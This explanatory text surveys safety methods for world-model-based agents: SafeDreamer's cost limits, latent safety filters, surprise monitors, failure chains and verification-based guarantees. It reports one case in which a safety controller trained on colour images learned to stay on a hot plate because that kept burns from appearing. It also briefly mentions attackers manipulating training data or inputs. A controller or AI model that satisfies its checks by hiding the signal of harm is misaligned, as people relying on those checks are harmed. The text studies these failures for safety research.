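Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, extended DreamerV3 with a safety cost. The simulator reports a cost for events such as collisions, and the world model learns to predict it alongside the reward. In the version that plans before acting, the planner samples action sequences as in the cross-entropy method, with some proposals from a policy trained only for reward. It adds up each plan's predicted costs $\hat c_k$ over $H$ steps and scales the sum to a whole episode of $L$ steps:

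$$\hat C = \frac{L}{H} \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat c_k .$$

A plan is acceptable if $\hat C$ is below a limit $b$. If enough plans are acceptable, the planner ranks only those, by predicted reward. Otherwise it ranks all plans by predicted cost, lowest first.

Suppose plans have 15 steps, episodes have 1,000, and the cost limit is 2. A single predicted collision with a cost of 1 gives $\hat C \approx 67$ if we ignore the discount, so the planner excludes that plan however high its reward. But if nearly every sampled plan includes a collision, the agent still acts, following a plan with a low predicted cost, because the procedure has no separate rule for stopping.

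A second version ranks the acceptable plans by reward minus a weighted cost, $\hat R - \lambda \hat C$. The cost includes a learned estimate of costs after the plan ends, and the weight $\lambda$ adapts to the costs the agent actually incurs. A third version uses the same trade-off to train a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts and doesn't plan at run time.

Huang and colleagues tested these agents on simulated robots that had to reach goals without hitting objects. On five tasks with camera images, the safety cost fell to nearly zero after two million training steps. The third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on Dreamer, with 94.3% lower cost. This is the paper's most striking result, but the third version does not check a plan before acting, so the result supports using predicted costs in training more than it supports inspecting plans at run time.

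In one task with moving obstacles, the first version, which uses planning, earned more reward than the trained policy. A planner that used the true simulator struggled to stay safe in the same task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and the lack of any estimate of later costs. Even with a perfect model, a planner's predictions don't include collisions that happen after the last predicted step.

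A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters. One robot might scratch a table on every trip, at a cost of 1, while another causes damage costing 1,000 on one trip in a thousand. Both have an average cost of 1 per trip. Wang and colleagues, in the October 2026 review *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish these limits from limits on the probability of an event and from rules that every run must obey. They add that a cost defined only by collisions may omit spills, dropped objects or excessive force. An agent can then cause these harms while staying within its limit.

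### Safety filters

Several later systems build on predicted costs. According to Wang and colleagues, PIGDreamer uses privileged state during training to help an agent whose sensors show only part of the situation, and ActSafe keeps a cautious set of safe policies while the agent explores. FOSP starts with a policy learned from recordings and fine-tunes it under safety constraints. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy offline on DreamerV3 rollouts that include safety estimates.

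Another approach leaves the planner or policy alone and checks each action it proposes. *AnySafe* (2025) describes such a latent safety filter. A classifier learns which representations count as failures, and a safety value function is trained on the world model's predictions. In its simplest form, that function satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(g(z,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $\ell(z)$ is a safety margin that is zero or negative in a failure. $V(z)$ is the smallest margin that the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If a proposed action leads to a state with too low a value, the filter substitutes a safer action.

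The value function can detect danger before a failure occurs. Suppose the point on the line can coast, its speed can fall by only 1 per step, and there is a cliff at 10. If the point is at position 6 with a speed of 3, it can brake through 8 and stop at 9. If it is at position 7 with the same speed, it moves to 9 and then reaches the cliff even with maximum braking, so $V$ is already 0 at 7 although the margin there is still 3.

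AnySafe also lets the constraint change while the robot is in use. It counts a state as a failure if the similarity between the state's representation and the specified constraint exceeds a calibrated threshold. The filter therefore depends on a representation in which dangerous situations resemble one another and differ from safe ones.

### Hazards missing from the representation

A representation trained for prediction or planning may not separate safe transitions from hazardous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines a case where the agent's own sensors measure its position and speed, but an obstacle appears only in the camera image. The paper groups similar transitions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous transitions, a filter that treats them alike has to block the safe ones or let the hazardous ones through.

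In the planner's own representation, almost every safe transition shared a cell with a hazard, even when the world model learned to predict labels during training. In a separate representation built for safety, fewer than half did. A separate encoder therefore gave the filter a better chance of stopping the agent only when necessary, but engineers need to know which hazards to train it on.

An encoder cannot recover information that the sensors never provided. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives a simulated example in which a robot drives onto a hot plate. In the colour images, burns become visible only after the robot leaves the plate. A safety controller trained on these images stops on the plate, because staying there keeps burns from appearing. With an infrared camera, which shows the heat directly, the controller accelerates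 off the plate.

The first controller did what its training favoured. The failure would be hard to find by checking the controller's predictions, because an accurate prediction of the next colour image would show an undamaged robot for as long as the robot stayed where it was.

### What inspection can miss

When a model predicts representations, people usually need a separately trained decoder to turn its rollouts into images they can inspect. Maes and colleagues trained one for LeWorldModel after the model was finished. Its images of the simulated robot arm showed the overall scene and the cube's movement correctly, but lost details such as the gripper's angle over longer rollouts.

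A decoder learns what images usually look like, so a decoded image can look plausible even when the representation contains little information about a detail such as the gripper's angle. The plan may also be wrong even when the image is accurate, because the planner compares representations and never uses the decoded image. Inspectors would need to check the quantities that determine safety, such as clearance or contact force, against measurements from real runs.

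A policy trained in imagination, meaning on a world model's predictions, chooses actions without producing a plan that engineers can inspect. Engineers could run the world model alongside the version of SafeDreamer that uses such a policy and display the predicted result of each action, but this wouldn't show why the policy chose that action or which of the world model's errors it learned during training.

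Using a world model to test a policy helps only if the two make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that a shared representation or shared data can cause both to fail together. Suppose the policy and the world model each miss a glass in 10% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 1% of scenes. But if they learned from the same recordings and fail in the same scenes, both miss it in 10%, and the test catches none of the policy's misses.

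### Stopping when the prediction is wrong

A surprise monitor compares the prediction with what the camera shows next,

$$\text{surprise}_{t+1} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 ,$$

and could stop the agent when the difference exceeds a threshold. It needs no list of hazards, which is attractive in a kitchen or a street where nobody can list them all.

Maes and colleagues tested whether LeWorldModel's prediction error rises after impossible events. They compared normal recordings from Two-Room, Push-T and OGBench-Cube with versions in which an object or the agent suddenly changed colour, and versions in which objects or the agent jumped to random positions. Prediction error rose sharply after the jumps, a statistically significant increase in all three environments ($p < 0.01$). The increase after colour changes was smaller and not significant.

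Other models responded differently. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both kinds of change in Two-Room and Push-T. On OGBench-Cube, DINO-WM showed no significant increase for either kind, and PLDM's increase was weak and inconsistent. A monitor's sensitivity therefore depends on the model and the scene, even for an event as extreme as a cube jumping across the table.

Maes and colleagues present LeWorldModel's weak response to colour changes as a sign that it is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. This could be a weakness in a safety monitor, because a warning light that turns red or a hob that starts to glow changes colour without moving. The model also preserves little information about the cube's rotation, so a cube that suddenly turned might cause little surprise, though the experiment did not include this case.

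Like an uncertainty penalty, a monitor would miss any danger that the model predicts correctly. Only a cost function or constraint can mark such an outcome as bad. Because the comparison needs the next frame, the monitor can react to a jump or an unexpected contact only after it happens.

If prediction error exceeds the stopping threshold on one frame in a thousand during normal operation, a robot that makes ten predictions a second will stop about every 100 seconds. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets small, slowly growing errors pass. The LeWorldModel test measured average responses to staged events and did not set a threshold, count false alarms or stop an agent.

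Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Domberg and Schildbach used a world model's prediction errors to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. They point out that a large error does not identify its cause, which could be a faulty sensor, a change in the surroundings or a command that the motors never carried out. Detecting the problem also does not show that the quadcopter could recover in time.

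### One failure from observation to action

Wang and colleagues use a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle to show how these safeguards can fail together. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and needs half a second to react, then 1 metre to brake. It must start reacting at least 2 metres before the obstacle.

1. **Observation.** The camera showed a box a few seconds ago, but a table now hides it. The current frame is accurate but incomplete.
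2. **State.** The model's memory no longer contains the box.
3. **Prediction.** Starting from this incomplete state, the model predicts a clear path.
4. **Planning.** The predicted path has no collision cost, so the plan passes the safety check. If an ensemble shares the same memory, its members may all agree, and an uncertainty penalty will not help.
5. **Action.** The box comes into view when the robot is 1.5 metres away. Surprise now rises, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop.

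Under the review's rule, the failure belongs to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong. That stage is the state if an earlier frame showed the box, and otherwise the observation. Investigators could not tell which from a report of the collision alone. They would need the earlier frames, the predictions and a record of when the brakes engaged.

Recording the wrong action can cause another error. Suppose a planner plans to move the point at 5 by $+2$, but a safety filter replaces this action with 0, so the point stays at 5. If the system stores the planned action with the next frame, it creates the false frame pair "at 5, move by $+2$, still at 5". A model trained on many such pairs may learn that a dangerous action has no effect. The log must contain the executed action, as well as the proposed action if engineers want to study the filter.

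Attackers can also cause failures deliberately by manipulating a model's training data or the inputs it receives in use.

The review cites 163 works, but its example is hypothetical, and there is little evidence for a complete chain of this kind. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about predictions, the choice between plans, executed behaviour and operation over time. Many studies establish a failure in prediction or in the choice between plans, but fewer follow it into actions and later updates. Studies of real systems often report a collision or an anomaly without the intermediate records needed to tell whether the world model, the cost function, the timing or the controller caused it.

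Wang and colleagues also found no single evaluation that measures all five of these: internal state, the ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely intervention and the restoration of an earlier version. Direct evidence on the safety of world models is much sparser than evidence from neighbouring fields such as reinforcement learning and robotics. Wang and colleagues chose works for their relevance to specific claims and do not claim that the review is exhaustive, so these gaps describe only the literature they examined.

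### Whether capable agents already contain a world model

Engineers may not always be able to choose whether an agent has a world model. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain one, in the sense that a tester can recover it from the agent's choices.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes it fully and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also accept multi-step goals and achieve each goal with a probability close to the best possible.

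The proof makes the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose a step right from position 5 succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the point where it is. The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can step left first and then succeed in at most $k$ of 100 attempts at the move from 5, or step right first and then succeed in more than $k$ of 100 attempts. The agent has to return to 5 before each attempt.

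The agent's first step shows which result it is better prepared for. A good agent steps right at $k = 60$, because more than 60 successes are almost certain, and left at $k = 95$. The best possible agent switches at $k = 80$, so the tester estimates the probability of success as 0.8. Even an agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate must switch between 78 and 82. Repeating the test for other positions and actions recovers the rest of the environment's rules, and longer goals make the estimates more precise.

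If the result extends to real agents, an agent built without an explicit world model still has an implicit one, which is harder to examine. In principle, a tester could extract a capable policy's predictions and check them for errors before anyone used the policy.

This reading faces several objections. A robot with a camera sees only part of its surroundings, and most robot policies do not accept goals about how many of a hundred attempts succeed. The theorem also concerns what a tester can infer from behaviour, not what happens inside the network. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would meet its conditions, although no part of the table makes a prediction. The recovered model describes only the states that the tester has defined, so it would not reveal a hazard the tester left out. Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only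 immediate outcomes, which can succeed without information about the full effects of their actions.

### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees on an explicit world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model.

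Verification is a stronger requirement than SafeDreamer's cost limit. SafeDreamer estimates the costs of sampled plans, whereas a verifier would have to establish a limit that covers everything the system might do within the model. Testing cannot easily provide such assurance for rare events, because a system with no accidents in 1,000 independent trials could still have an accident rate of about 0.3%.

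The main objection is that the proof is about the model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm within the model is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world assign to any event over the same period. Then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \eta .$$

If the one-step predictions are off by at most $e$ in this sense, $\eta$ can be as large as $eH$ after $H$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $e$ is 0.001 and $H$ is 100, the guarantee for the real world is only that the probability of harm is at most about 10%. Improving the proof would hardly change this figure, because almost all of it comes from the model's error. For a learned model, $e$ may be unknown in situations that the recordings do not cover.

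The model can include a range of possible environments, and the guarantee then holds if the real one is among them. For the point near a cliff, the model might allow any gust of up to 2 instead of predicting each gust. But a wider range makes useful behaviour harder to prove safe. If gusts of 2 can occur at every step and the point can move back by only 1, no strategy can guarantee that it stays away from the cliff indefinitely.

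Existing methods provide safety guarantees in restricted settings. Wang and colleagues describe VELM, which learns an interpretable model of the environment, calculates which states the agent could reach and builds a filter that blocks unsafe actions. They stress that any formal guarantee holds only under its assumptions about the state, dynamics, disturbances and constraints.

Those assumptions are much harder to state for a world model trained on camera images. A rule such as "do not break the glass" has no obvious definition in terms of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. Engineers could train a probe to detect a broken glass, but the guarantee would then also depend on the probe and on whether the encoder had kept the glass in the representation.
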